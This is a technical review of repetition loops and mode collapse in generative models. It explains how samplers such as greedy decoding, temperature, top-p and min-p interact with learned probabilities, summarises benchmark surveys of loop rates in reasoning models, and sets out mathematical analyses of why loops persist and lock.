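# Repetition loops and mode collapse in generative models: causes, triggers and effects on evaluation

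## How generative models produce output, and the ways they get stuck

A generative model is a program that produces new text, images or sound resembling its training data. Such models sometimes get stuck. In a repetition loop, the model repeats the same span within one output, often until it reaches a preset length limit. In mode collapse, the model returns nearly the same output each time a user repeats a request, although many others would be valid. Some language models also keep working on a problem without ever reaching an answer.

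These failures cost money because a looping request ties up hardware that other requests need. *DharmaOCR* (Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026), a company's study of models that transcribe scanned documents, found that one looping request can nearly double the processing time for a whole set of requests. They also complicate testing, because a benchmark usually marks a missing answer as wrong even if the model could have found the right one.

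### From probabilities to text

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most are autoregressive, meaning they produce one token at a time, each conditioned on all the earlier ones. Given the words "The ship sailed out of the", a model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. Suppose "harbour" gets 50%, "port" 25%, "bay" 15% and "fog" 10%. A separate rule, the sampler, picks one of them and appends it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. The cycle ends when the sampler picks a special end token or the output reaches the token limit. No step checks the text as a whole for repetition.

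The simplest sampler is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, here "harbour". Temperature is a number T that divides every logit before the logits are converted to probabilities. This has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling, so a T below 1 sharpens the distribution and a T above 1 flattens it. Top-p sampling keeps only the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, then rescales their probabilities.

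| Next token | Model's probability | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 | Top-p with p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| harbour | 50% | 72% | 37% | 56% |
| port | 25% | 18% | 26% | 28% |
| bay | 15% | 7% | 20% | 17% |
| fog | 10% | 3% | 17% | 0% |

Top-k and min-p sampling work like top-p except for the cutoff. Top-k keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens, and min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the most probable token's.

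Top-p dates from a 2019 study of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, by Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, showed that searching for the most probable text yields dull and repetitive writing. The opposite had seemed likely, because a good model should rate human-like text as probable. The researchers generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens, and counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with a phrase repeated at least three times. Under greedy decoding, 73.66% of passages were repetitive, compared with 0.28% of human-written ones. Under beam search, which tracks several candidate continuations in parallel and favours the most probable, 28.94% were repetitive with 16 candidates.

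The model assigned human text much lower probability than its own greedy output. Human text had a perplexity of 12.38, compared with 1.50 for greedy output, where perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to the model on average. People regularly use less predictable, more informative words. Holtzman and colleagues conjectured that this is a property of language itself, since speakers avoid stating the obvious, and that larger models trained to predict one word at a time would therefore probably not fix the problem.

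Sampling from the full distribution reduced repetition to 0.22%, but it raised perplexity to 22.73 and made the text incoherent. This happened because the tail of the distribution holds tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together create a sizeable chance of a bad pick. Cutting the tail with top-p at 0.95 brought repetition to 0.36% and perplexity to 13.13, both close to the human figures. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) later justified such cuts theoretically in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, proving that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has a nonzero probability in real text. However, once a model gives the next token of a loop a probability of 90% or more, top-p at 0.9 leaves no other candidate. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, call this state locked.

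Repetition penalties counter loops by lowering the logits of tokens that have already appeared. A presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount, a frequency penalty subtracts more with each occurrence, and a multiplicative penalty divides positive logits (and multiplies negative ones) by a number slightly above 1. None of these penalties distinguishes a loop from repetition that the text needs. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) set a multiplicative penalty of 1.30 on a small model from Google's Gemma 4 family and asked it for a Rust program. In 22 of 30 attempts, the code ran to the maximum length with steadily worse syntax. The penalty had made the correct command `writeln!` less likely after its first uses, and the model substituted `writable!`, which does not exist. A penalty of 1.15 did not harm the code in their tests.

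Diffusion models work on the whole output at once. During training, developers add random noise to real images and teach a network to estimate that noise. To make a new image, the sampler starts from pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at each of several steps, while the user's prompt steers the estimates. Similarly, diffusion language models start from a row of blanks and fill in many positions at each step. An image model always finishes because it runs for a fixed number of steps on a canvas of fixed size. When it gets stuck, it usually makes images that are too much alike. A diffusion language model can also repeat words within one text.

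### Four failures

A tight loop is a span of text repeated verbatim. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) gave a 750-million-parameter model the start of an encyclopedia passage about a lunar crater and decoded greedily. The model wrote a plausible sentence about the crater's age, then one placing it on "the southern edge of the northern highlands", which it repeated again and again. In the model's human-written training corpus, only 0.02% of sentences repeat the previous one.

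In a soft loop, a model continues the format of a list but repeats the same entry. For example, a Gemma 4 model numbered a list of constellations correctly up to 88 but gave "Volans" for each of the last 41 entries.

Unresolved self-correction is harder to spot because the words keep changing. It mostly occurs in reasoning models, which write out their working (the reasoning trace) before they answer. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a trace from OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small reasoning model, on a contest problem: how many eight-digit numbers use each of the digits 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22? The model correctly worked out that the digits in the odd positions must sum to 18, as must those in the even positions. It then set the last digit aside but still required the other three even-position digits to sum to 18, which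 would force the last digit to be 0. The model flagged the contradiction in its trace, started over, and reached the same contradiction through the same error five more times.

Much stronger systems do this as well. *Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics* (2026) describes an AI system working on research mathematics that responded to an obstruction by proposing a new route, which led to the same obstruction in different notation. This could go on for hours if nobody stepped in. The cycle reliably ended when each proposed route had to come with a statement of what would falsify it, and a running record was kept of what had already been ruled out. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) defines a reasoning loop by content, as repeatedly resuming from a step already found wrong. Lazaridis and colleagues call this failure "doom looping", a term others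 use for verbatim loops. A loop in content can also become a verbatim one. In the traces that Duan, Pang and colleagues examined in *Circular Reasoning* (2026), the sentences began to repeat in meaning before they repeated in wording.

Mode collapse occurs when a model's outputs concentrate on a few of the many valid ones. For example, a model asked a hundred times for a short story about a lighthouse might return the same keeper, the same storm and the same rescued sailor in ninety of them. Each story may be well written, so the problem is visible only when someone compares many outputs, whereas a repetition loop is visible in a single output.

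A model can loop without mode collapse, or the reverse, because the two faults depend on different probabilities. Looping depends on what the model predicts once a span has already occurred several times, while variety depends on how widely it spreads its probability over whole outputs, including the early choices that steer a text. A model may therefore begin in many different ways and fall into a different loop each time. After Lazaridis and colleagues partly repaired a Gemma 4 model, for example, the four runs that still failed settled on different constellations. Holtzman and colleagues also found that two decoding methods could give GPT-2 equally varied outputs but different rates of repetition. They measured similarity across outputs with Self-BLEU, which scores how many short word sequences a text shares with the other generated texts. Beam search with 16 candidates and top-k sampling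 at temperature 0.7 both scored 0.44, against 0.31 for human text, but beam search produced more than three times as many repetitive endings. Greedy decoding always returns the same answer to the same prompt, so identical answers under it are not evidence of mode collapse.

Model collapse is the decay that occurs when developers train each new generation of models on text or images produced by earlier models. Rare content disappears first, and later generations drift further from the original human data. Mode collapse is a different problem, which can appear in a single model trained entirely on human-made data.

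### Measuring loops and lost variety

Most loop detectors count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. A common score is the share of n-grams that repeat earlier ones, calculated as 1 minus the ratio of distinct n-grams to all n-grams. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) applies this score to models that listen and talk at the same time, using four-word runs in windows of 32 words. It sets the threshold at 0.30 because at that level the same phrase recurs three times within a window. *LoopGuard* (2026) uses cruder signs measured over the whole text: a share of unique tokens below 20% and high redundancy under lossless compression.

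Distinct-n is the same fraction without the subtraction, and researchers usually compute it over many outputs pooled together. If a model answers a prompt ten times with the same 20-word sentence, and no pair of neighbouring words recurs within that sentence, each answer has a distinct-2 of 1 but the pool has a distinct-2 of 0.1. A single long loop would also lower the pooled score, so researchers need to check individual outputs too. Distinct-n also misses paraphrase. To detect it, researchers use a second model to convert each output into a vector, then average the similarity between pairs of vectors. This average stays high when the outputs tell the same story in different words. High similarity is a fault only when the prompt has many good answers.

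Truncation rate, the share of outputs cut off by the token limit, can be measured without defining repetition, but it does not distinguish between loops, unresolved self-correction and sound work that needed more tokens. After Lazaridis and colleagues trained a model from Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight family, to avoid loops, a detector no longer found repetition in any of the 181 outputs it had flagged before, but 113 of them still reached the limit. Some researchers therefore combine truncation with repetition detection. Cardoso and colleagues count an output as degenerate only if it both reaches the limit and repeats n-grams. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026) uses a similar double condition for loops and a separate label for endless reconsideration that never becomes verbatim repetition.

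Reported rates depend heavily on where a study draws the line. Pipis and colleagues ran reasoning models with greedy decoding on problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics contest, and counted a response as looping if some 30-gram appeared at least 20 times. They then tried looser rules on the same models:

| Model | 10-gram, 10 times | 10-gram, 20 times | 10-gram, 40 times | 30-gram, 20 times |
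|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 74% | 58% | 52% | 49% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 84% | 59% | 38% | 30% |
| QwQ-32B | 49% | 16% | 6% | 4% |

QwQ-32B loops in half of its responses or in almost none, depending on the rule used to detect loops. The choice of rule also changes how models compare. OpenThinker3-1.5B, which was trained on QwQ-32B's outputs, loops more than seven times as often as QwQ-32B under the strict rule, but less than twice as often under the loosest. Its order relative to R1-Distill-Qwen-7B also reverses. When the researchers read the responses that only the loosest rule had caught, nearly all were false alarms, such as an algebraic expression repeated for legitimate reasons in the working. That favours the strict rule for long mathematical traces, though not necessarily for short answers. For ordinary chat models, the researchers halved the required count to 10.

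### Where the cause may lie

When a model gets stuck, the cause may be the sampler, the probabilities the model has learned, the training objective that shaped them, or a lack of ability. Changing the sampler is the easiest test, but it rarely identifies the cause by itself. Greedy decoding, for example, can only loop when the model gives the repeated token the highest probability, so the learned probabilities also contribute. Even a well-trained model may have learned the wrong behavior if its objective was unsuitable, such as one that rewards only the single best answer and not variety. If the model lacks a fact or method, breaking the loop will not provide it.

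Pipis and colleagues tried to separate the effect of decoding from that of learned probabilities in one trace, where OpenThinker3-1.5B had fallen into a loop on a problem about pairing letters into words. They cut the trace where the final loop began and had both the student and its teacher continue from there. Under greedy decoding, all five of the student's continuations looped and none of the teacher's did. They then sampled 50 continuations from each model and used GPT-5 to check whether each contained at least one insight needed for the solution. At temperature 0.7, one of the student's continuations did, compared with 34 of the teacher's; at temperature 1, the counts were 8 and 32. Randomness therefore helped the student somewhat, but most of the gap came from the probabilities it had learned. A test based only on the greedy loop would have missed the progress the student made in those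 8 samples.

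## Surveys of models and inputs: where repetition loops appear

A single trace shows only how one model got stuck on one problem. To learn how often models loop and what triggers this, researchers run many models on many prompts and count the loops. Two such surveys of reasoning models have conflicting results on whether larger models loop less, partly because they count different kinds of loop.

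### Loops on contest problems

Pipis and colleagues ran nine open reasoning models on the 60 problems of the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests. For each problem, they sampled 20 responses at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, with a limit of 30,000 tokens and no repetition penalty. They counted loops by the strict rule, which requires a 30-gram to appear at least 20 times. Every model looped at temperature 0, and loops became rarer as the temperature rose. Temperature 0 amounts to greedy decoding, so the 20 responses to each problem are nearly identical, and the effective sample size for the rates below is closer to 60 than to 1,200.

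Within each family, larger models looped less. The R1-Distill-Qwen models looped in 76% of responses at 1.5 billion parameters, 49% at 7 billion and 37% at 32 billion. OpenThinker3 looped in 30% at 1.5 billion and 10% at 7 billion. Its teacher, QwQ-32B, looped in 4%.

A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop no more than the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues take the gap between the student's 30% and the teacher's 4% as a sign of imperfect learning. They also reproduced such loops in small models trained on an artificial graph task. But the 1.5-billion-parameter student is also about 20 times smaller than its teacher, so the comparison can't separate the effects of imitation and size. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B has about as many parameters as QwQ-32B but looped nine times as often, so something besides size must matter, although the two models also differ in their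 training data.

Most models looped more on harder problems. The researchers ranked the problems in each contest by how often a given model solved them at temperature 0.8, then compared the five hardest with the five easiest. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of the hard problems and 13% of the easy ones. Microsoft's two Phi-4 reasoning models looped more on the easy problems. They often found the answer, presented it, and then repeated sentences like "We'll produce answer in plain text" until they reached the length limit. These loops began after the model had solved the problem, so a loop does not always mean that the problem was too hard.

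The chat versions of Qwen2.5-Math and Phi-4 barely looped, while the corresponding reasoning models looped heavily. Pipis and colleagues suspect the training traces are responsible because they contain a lot of restating and backtracking. In the Phi-4 family, a light round of reward training barely changed the share of responses that looped, from 43% to 45%. The patterns for size and for teacher and student also held on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions.

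### LoopBench

Duan and colleagues designed LoopBench, a benchmark of 700 items, to provoke loops. It has 100 items for each of seven tasks. Three tasks require arithmetic to hundreds of digits: square roots, long division and Newton's method for finding roots. The other four are the Tower of Hanoi, puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, path planning on a grid, and logical paradoxes. A fixed instruction requires the model to write out every step.

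The benchmark separates two kinds of loop. In a numerical loop, a digit or group of digits repeats for more than 500 tokens in total. In a statement loop, a sentence or group of sentences repeats more often than a set threshold. The researchers ran open models at temperatures of 0.1, 0.6 and 1.0, each with a multiplicative repetition penalty of 1.1. They ran commercial models at the providers' default settings. The table shows selected results, with the open models at temperature 0.6. Base models have had only the initial text-prediction training, while instruction-tuned models have also been trained to follow requests.

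| Model | Type | Numerical loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B-base | Base | 20.6% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 17.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Reasoning | 22.0% | 5.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Reasoning | 19.1% | 37.1% |
| MiMo-V2-Flash (thinking) | Commercial service | 18.6% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (thinking) | Commercial service | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | Commercial service | 4.4% | 0.3% |

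Models of every type fell into digit loops, but statement loops occurred mostly in reasoning models. This fits what Pipis and colleagues saw in chat models and the reasoning versions of them. The figures for commercial models are harder to interpret, since a provider may stop loops on its own servers or return only a summary of the reasoning.

The numerical rates can also count correct answers as loops. One published example asks for 700 decimal digits of the square root of 99,980,001. The root is exactly 9,999, so all 700 digits are zeros, and a model that writes each digit as one token would exceed the 500-token threshold by answering correctly. Any items like this one inflate the numerical rate, most of all for models that follow the instruction. Another example asks for the solution to a Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The prompt accepts a description of the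 pattern instead, but a model that starts listing the moves can't finish within a normal token limit.

LoopBench provokes far more loops than other hard tests. At temperature 0.6, Qwen3-32B looped on 31% of LoopBench items, 1% of 200 graduate-level questions and none of the 30 problems from AIME 2025. Difficulty alone is unlikely to explain the gap. LoopBench also requires long, exact outputs with every step shown, which probably contributes.

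The two surveys also show that a model's loop rate depends on the sampler. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B looped on 17% of the AIME 2025 problems in the survey by Duan and colleagues at temperature 0.1, but in 49% of greedy responses in the survey by Pipis and colleagues, who used no penalty and a different loop definition. On LoopBench, the same model looped on 92% of items at temperature 0.1, 62% at 0.6 and 19% at 1.0. The researchers changed top-k and top-p along with the temperature, so the drop can't be attributed to temperature alone. In Phi-4-reasoning, numerical loops instead rose from 20% at the lowest temperature to 39% at the highest.

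### Do larger models loop less?

Duan and colleagues report no significant correlation between a model's size and its tendency to loop, which seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues, but both teams found that larger models in the R1-Distill-Qwen family loop less. On LoopBench at temperature 0.6, the family's combined loop rate fell from 62% at 7 billion parameters to 56% at 14 billion and 50% at 32 billion.

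The lack of an overall correlation comes partly from comparing models with different training. It also comes from adding the two kinds of loop together, as the results for the Qwen3 reasoning models show:

| Temperature | Kind of loop | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Numerical | 25.3% | 29.6% | 33.4% |
| 0.1 | Statement | 10.3% | 7.1% | 7.6% |
| 0.6 | Numerical | 18.9% | 22.0% | 26.4% |
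| 0.6 | Statement | 10.4% | 5.4% | 4.3% |
| 1.0 | Numerical | 8.6% | 13.4% | 18.0% |
| 1.0 | Statement | 2.1% | 1.3% | 0.9% |

Numerical loops become more common with model size at all three settings. Statement loops are rarer at 32 billion parameters than at 8 billion, although they increase slightly from 14 to 32 billion at the lowest temperature. The combined rate at temperature 0.6 is therefore almost flat, at 29%, 27% and 31%. The rule used by Pipis and colleagues would mainly detect statement loops, because it was applied to contest solutions, which consist mostly of sentences and short formulas. The two surveys broadly agree on statement loops.

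The rise in numerical loops with model size is less general. Among the Qwen2.5 instruction-tuned models at temperature 0.1, the numerical rate was about 50% at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. In the R1-Distill-Qwen family it fell from 31% at 7 billion to 21% at 32 billion. At temperature 1.0, statement loops fell by only about 1 percentage point from the smallest Qwen3 model to the largest, while numerical loops rose by 9. This rise can't be explained by smaller models getting caught in repeated sentences before they reach the long strings of digits. Perhaps the larger Qwen3 models more often carry out the full calculation as instructed, which would expose them to both real loops and false alarms. Testing this would require checking the flagged outputs against the correct digits.

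All of the models discussed so far date from 2025 or earlier, and newer measurements are inconclusive. Chen and Wang asked five models for structured output such as tables and data records, and collected 360 responses from each. Qwen3-4B looped until the token limit in 59 responses, and the larger Qwen3-8B did so in 86. The responses came from only 24 prompts, so a few prompts could have produced the difference.

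Loops also occur in much larger models. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (Weidmann, Roush and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 1.5 to 120 billion parameters with DRY, a penalty on tokens that would extend a verbatim match with earlier text. DRY roughly halved the loop rate in the models of 70 and 120 billion parameters. The developers had compressed these two models by storing their numbers at lower precision, which may itself affect looping.

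Instead of looping verbatim, a model can also fail in ways that a loop detector misses. Lazaridis and colleagues found that Gemma 4 models with 26 and 31 billion parameters often kept correcting themselves on difficult factual prompts without settling on an answer. In one response, the model revisited the title of a single television episode for thousands of tokens. Some of these responses eventually became verbatim loops, but in others the model kept rephrasing its doubts until it reached the length limit.

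### Repeating a fact or inventing one

A drop in repetition may also mean that the model has started making things up. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) asked models to list more answers than actually exist. A typical prompt began a list of 25 colours in the Olympic rings, which have only five. The main test set had 95 such questions on well-known topics, each with at most 15 correct answers. The models generated their lists with greedy decoding, and the researchers classified each item as correct, invented or repeated.

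Pythia offers the cleanest comparison because its eight models differ in size but share the same training data. Smaller Pythia models gave a few facts and then repeated them. Larger ones repeated less, both because they gave more correct answers and because they invented more. When the questions were about made-up people and works, and so had no right answer, the share of invented answers rose from about 15% in models below a billion parameters to over 30% in larger ones. Longer training had a similar effect. After only 2 to 4 billion training tokens, a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters mainly repeated itself, while later checkpoints gave more correct and more invented answers.

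Instruction-tuned versions also tended to repeat less and invent more. Llama 3 70B was an exception because its tuned version more often stopped early or changed the subject.

Within a single response, models followed the same order in reverse, moving from correct answers to invented ones and finally to repetition as a list grew longer. Random sampling reduced repetition but produced more invented answers, which are harder for a reader to notice. Ivgi and colleagues interpret repetition and invention as alternative fallbacks when a model lacks knowledge.

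This interpretation is plausible for factual lists, but the test makes some failure almost inevitable, because a model must repeat or invent something unless it stops before filling all 25 places. The researchers therefore also tried prompts with no fixed list length and with examples of how to abstain, and the models still invented answers. Their count of repeated facts also differs from a count of loops, because it includes single duplicates. Still, the results are a reason not to treat a falling loop rate as proof of better knowledge.

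### Formats and inputs that trigger loops

Surveys can show that loops are more common with certain prompts, but not which property of those prompts causes them. For example, hard contest problems tend to produce longer responses, which have more chances to loop, so the difficulty itself may not be the cause. Surveys also can't isolate the cause for prompts that ask for structured output.

Chen and Wang compared 12 prose-writing prompts with 24 prompts for structured output, including tables, logs, dialogue and JSON (a common format for data records). They used the samplers the models' developers recommend. Qwen3-4B looped in none of its prose responses but in 21% of its structured ones. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were 7% and 16%. Structured formats repeat the same field names and punctuation in every record, which could lead a model to repeat the contents too. But these prompts also often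 ask for a fixed number of items, so a model may run out of things to list, as in the tests by Ivgi and colleagues. The choice of prompts also matters, since three structured prompts accounted for 62 of the 109 loops that remained in four sets of runs with DRY switched on.

In *Repetition, Not Length*, Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of repetition and length in text-to-speech models, many of which produce audio one token at a time. These models often fail when the text repeats a word many times, but such text is also long. The researchers wrote sentences such as "The dog was very … big" with between 1 and 32 copies of a word in the gap. For each sentence with two or more copies, they also wrote a control that filled the gap with the same number of different words. They then transcribed the audio with a speech recogniser and counted how many of the requested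 words the model had spoken.

When the gap held at least six words, six models from three families produced exactly the right number in 94.3% of the controls but only 18.2% of the repetitive sentences, so length can't be the main cause. Failures also became gradually more common as the text became more regular. In a test on four of the models, renderings were exactly right 10% of the time when one word filled the gap, 48% when two words alternated, 74% with a cycle of four and 93% with a cycle of eight.

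Many of these failures were early stops or missing copies rather than loops. Among repetitive sentences with eight or more copies, 51% of renderings stopped early or contained too few copies, and 36% looped or contained too many. These figures include audio that the researchers later excluded. When asked for 128 copies, the models typically produced 17.

Increasing model size did not reliably improve accuracy on repetitive sentences. Llasa, a family of speech models built on Llama, gave exactly the right count in 13%, 17% and 12% of repetitive sentences at 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Qwen3-TTS improved from 8% at 0.6 billion parameters to 39% at 1.7 billion. Neither greedy decoding nor changes to the repetition penalty closed the gap between repetitive sentences and controls. The same gap appeared in F5-TTS, which does not generate one token at a time, so token-by-token generation can't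 be the only cause.

To partly test whether repetitive text fails because it is rare in the models' training data, Borodin and colleagues scored the sentences with two ordinary language models. Both gave the repetitive sentence a higher probability than its control in most pairs. The repetitive sentences were therefore not simply stranger text, although they may still have been rarer in the speech models' training data.

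The evidence that unusual input triggers loops is weaker for scanned documents. Cardoso and colleagues trained small transcription models on 39,680 mostly Brazilian Portuguese pages, including handwriting, forms, double columns and poor scans. They argue that small models specialised in transcription do worse on languages that were scarce in their training, but this argument concerns accuracy, and loops may have a different cause. Training models to avoid looping outputs reduced loop rates on the researchers' benchmark by up to 87.6% in relative terms. The finished 7-billion-parameter model looped on 0.40% of pages, and the 3-billion-parameter model on 0.20%. Training can therefore make loops rare on such documents, but showing that unfamiliar pages cause loops would require comparing them with familiar pages of similar length and layout.

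### Reports from developers and users

Developers and users also report loops in models that such surveys don't cover. These reports show that loops occur in practice, but they are usually poor evidence of how often, since people are more likely to write up a failure than an ordinary response. They also rarely include a comparison that could identify the cause.

The download pages for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B recommend running the models at a sufficiently high temperature, which Pipis and colleagues describe as common advice for avoiding loops. This suggests that the developers knew of the problem, but it doesn't show how often the models loop.

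*Jais 3* (2026) reports loop rates for six Arabic-focused language models with 0.9 to 375 billion parameters. After training on example responses, the models looped in 13.8% of cases on average, and a short further round of training aimed at loops reduced this to 1.2%. The developers attribute the loops to the training on examples. These measurements are stronger evidence than an anecdote, and they show that the problem persisted in models released in late 2026. But an average over six models doesn't show how size affects looping, and the developers were measuring the success of their own fix.

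Users sometimes link loops to poor results. *AgentVQA* (Gupta, Konan and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 1,000 questions about images and video. The researchers observed that GLM-4.1V-Thinking, an open reasoning model, got stuck in "thinking loops". It scored 35.4%, compared with 36.3% for the version without extended reasoning. That is a difference of about nine questions, and the two versions ran at different temperatures. The reasoning version did better on egocentric videos and games but worse on web, robotics and spatial planning questions. Loops may have caused some of its wrong answers, but the scores alone can't show how many.

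## Mathematical analysis: why a loop that has started continues

A model that has repeated a span a few times tends to keep repeating it. Surveys count these loops but don't explain why they continue, and several researchers have tried to derive the tendency from the model's probabilities. The first analysis considered only how likely each word is to follow another, while later ones allow the probabilities to change as the loop continues.

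### Words that many others lead to

Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation*, treat generation as a Markov chain, in which each word depends only on the word before it. A table B holds the probability of each word following each other word. Multiplying the table by itself k times gives the probability of getting from one word to another in exactly k steps, so the diagonal of the result holds the probabilities of returning to the starting word. The researchers define the average repetition probability as

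R = Σₖ trace(B²ᵏ) / sᵏ

where the trace is the sum of the diagonal and s is the average number of words that can follow a given word. The exponent is 2k because a repetition means going round a k-word loop twice, and dividing by sᵏ averages over the possible paths. Under greedy decoding, only one word can follow each word, so s is 1 and R can grow without limit.

Fu and colleagues then derive an upper limit on R that rises with a word's inflow, the total probability with which other words lead to it. The word "in" has a high inflow because it often follows words like "involved", "located" and "born". A text that keeps returning to the same word has more chances to take the same path again. The researchers therefore attribute repetition to human language itself, which has many words with high inflow. However, a higher upper limit on R doesn't prove that R itself is higher, so the derivation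 can't establish the cause without experiments.

As a test, they merged frequent pairs such as "involved in" into single units before training. When a language model was trained this way on Wikipedia text, 18% of the words it generated had already occurred shortly before, compared with 23% for an unmerged model using top-p sampling at 0.9. Human raters scored the two methods almost equally on repetition, at 3.40 and 3.38.

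Later work suggests that inflow is not the real cause of repetition. In *Repetition In Repetition Out*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) found that merging only the high-inflow pairs that were also part of repetitions in the training text worked about as well as merging all high-inflow pairs. Merging the same number of random high-inflow pairs did not help. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) examined the tokens on which repetition settles in 13 models. In 12 of them, at least one such token ranked in the top tenth by inflow, but common words tend to have high inflow. A comparison with tokens of similar frequency showed that these tokens were distinguished by how common they were rather than by their inflow.

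The Markov chain also leaves out earlier text. It gives "oranges" the same probability after "love" whether "I love oranges" has occurred once or fifty times. Fu and colleagues extend their result to models with a longer memory, but only if the probabilities at each step differ from the table by independent random amounts that average zero. A probability that rises with every repetition breaks that assumption, and Xu and colleagues object to the Markov model for this reason.

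### How repetition reinforces itself

To measure the rise, Xu and colleagues repeated a sentence up to 100 times and recorded the probability that their model gave each token in each copy. Feeding the model a fixed text instead of letting it write its own, a method called teacher forcing, let them measure the effect of repetition without waiting for the model to fall into a loop. They used 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens.

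After a single earlier occurrence, more than 90% of the tokens were more probable than they were the first time. The average probability kept rising with further copies until it levelled off. The share of tokens that were the model's top choice also rose, which makes a loop more likely to continue under greedy decoding. Even the random strings became more probable with repetition, so the effect doesn't require text that makes sense or that the model would have written.

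The effect was strongest for sentences with a high initial probability. When the researchers divided the Wikipedia sentences into five groups by initial probability, the groups that started higher also levelled off at higher probabilities. Greedy decoding favours such sentences, so its output is especially prone to repetition.

Chen and Wang extended these measurements to eleven instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and up to 200 copies. They report log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), which is 2.2 when the probability p is 90% and 6.9 when it is 99.9%. After 200 copies, the median log-odds ranged from 6 in Llama-3.2-3B to 18 in Gemma-2-9B. The model would leave the loop at a given token about once in 400 tries at log-odds of 6, and about once in 66 million at 18.

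### The probability that a loop survives

As long as a model stays in a loop, its context is fully determined. It consists of the text before the loop, a number of complete copies and the start of the next one. The next loop token therefore has a fixed probability at each position. Chen and Wang multiply these probabilities to calculate how likely the loop is to survive. For a span of L tokens, the probability of completing one more copy is

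Q = q₁ × q₂ × … × q_L

where each q is the probability of the next loop token after the sampler has made its changes. The probability of completing m more copies is the product of m such Q values, which differ because the probabilities change as copies accumulate. The formula holds for any sampler, including one with penalties. A single pass over the repeated text supplies all the numbers, so there is no need to generate thousands of loops.

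For example, under pure sampling, which draws from the model's full distribution, a 10-token span with a probability of 0.92 per token is repeated in full with probability Q = 0.92¹⁰, or about 0.43. If Q stayed constant, the expected number of further copies would be Q/(1 − Q), or about 0.8, so the loop would usually end quickly. Raising the per-token probability by about 8 percentage points, to 0.999, would raise Q to about 0.99 and the expected number of further copies to about 99, more than 100 times as many.

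With pure sampling, a model always has some chance of leaving a loop, because the formula that turns logits into probabilities gives every token a probability above zero. That chance can be tiny; the smallest that Chen and Wang measured at any position was about one in five trillion. If the chance of leaving shrank fast enough with each repetition, a loop could even last forever.

Whether a loop continues depends on how the logits change during it. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, compares a loop to a particle in a well that random noise can shake loose. The depth of the well corresponds to the gap Δ between the logits of the repeating token and its strongest rival, and the noise level corresponds to the temperature T. At low temperatures, the chance of leaving the loop at a given step is roughly e^(−Δ/T). With a gap of 7, this chance is about 1 in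 1,100 at temperature 1 and 1 in 1.2 million at temperature 0.5.

If the gap grew by a fixed amount with every copy, the loop would have some chance of lasting forever at any temperature. If the gap levels off, the model will eventually escape, though possibly not before the output ends. The gap levelled off in GPT-2 and the small Pythia models that Farid tested. For a loop with one likely exit per copy, the temperature at which half of all attempts are still looping after N copies is then about Δ/ln(N/0.69), where Δ is the gap. With a gap of 7, this temperature is 1.4 for 100 copies and 0.73 for 10,000. A model that stays in the loop throughout a short test may therefore escape in a longer one at the same temperature.

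### How truncation locks a loop

Truncation can remove the exits entirely, as when top-p at 0.9 leaves a repeating token with 90% as the only candidate. Chen and Wang prove a corresponding rule for each common sampler:

| Sampler | A position locks when the repeating token |
|---|---|
| Pure sampling | Never |
| Top-p at 0.9 | has a probability of at least 0.9 |
| Min-p at 0.1 | is more than 10 times as probable as its strongest rival |
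| Greedy decoding | is more probable than any rival |

Top-p at 0.9 locks both spans in the example above. Under pure sampling, the span at 0.92 would probably end before completing another copy, but with top-p it repeats until the token limit if its probabilities don't fall. Min-p can lock a position that top-p leaves open. For instance, min-p at 0.1 locks a token with 60% probability if no other token has more than 5%.

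A loop becomes inescapable only when every position in the span locks, so the span's least predictable token matters most. Across the eleven models, it took between 5 and 71 copies for half of the sentences to lock at every position. Chen and Wang then tested 150 spans per model, including English and Chinese sentences, dialogue, list items and code. With top-p sampling at 0.9, between 71% and 100% of the spans stayed locked throughout the last ten copies measured.

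In earlier theoretical work, Fu and colleagues noted that truncation at a fixed temperature can make repetition worse, because it concentrates probability on fewer words. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020), in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*, proved that truncation can produce endless text even from a model that would always stop under pure sampling.

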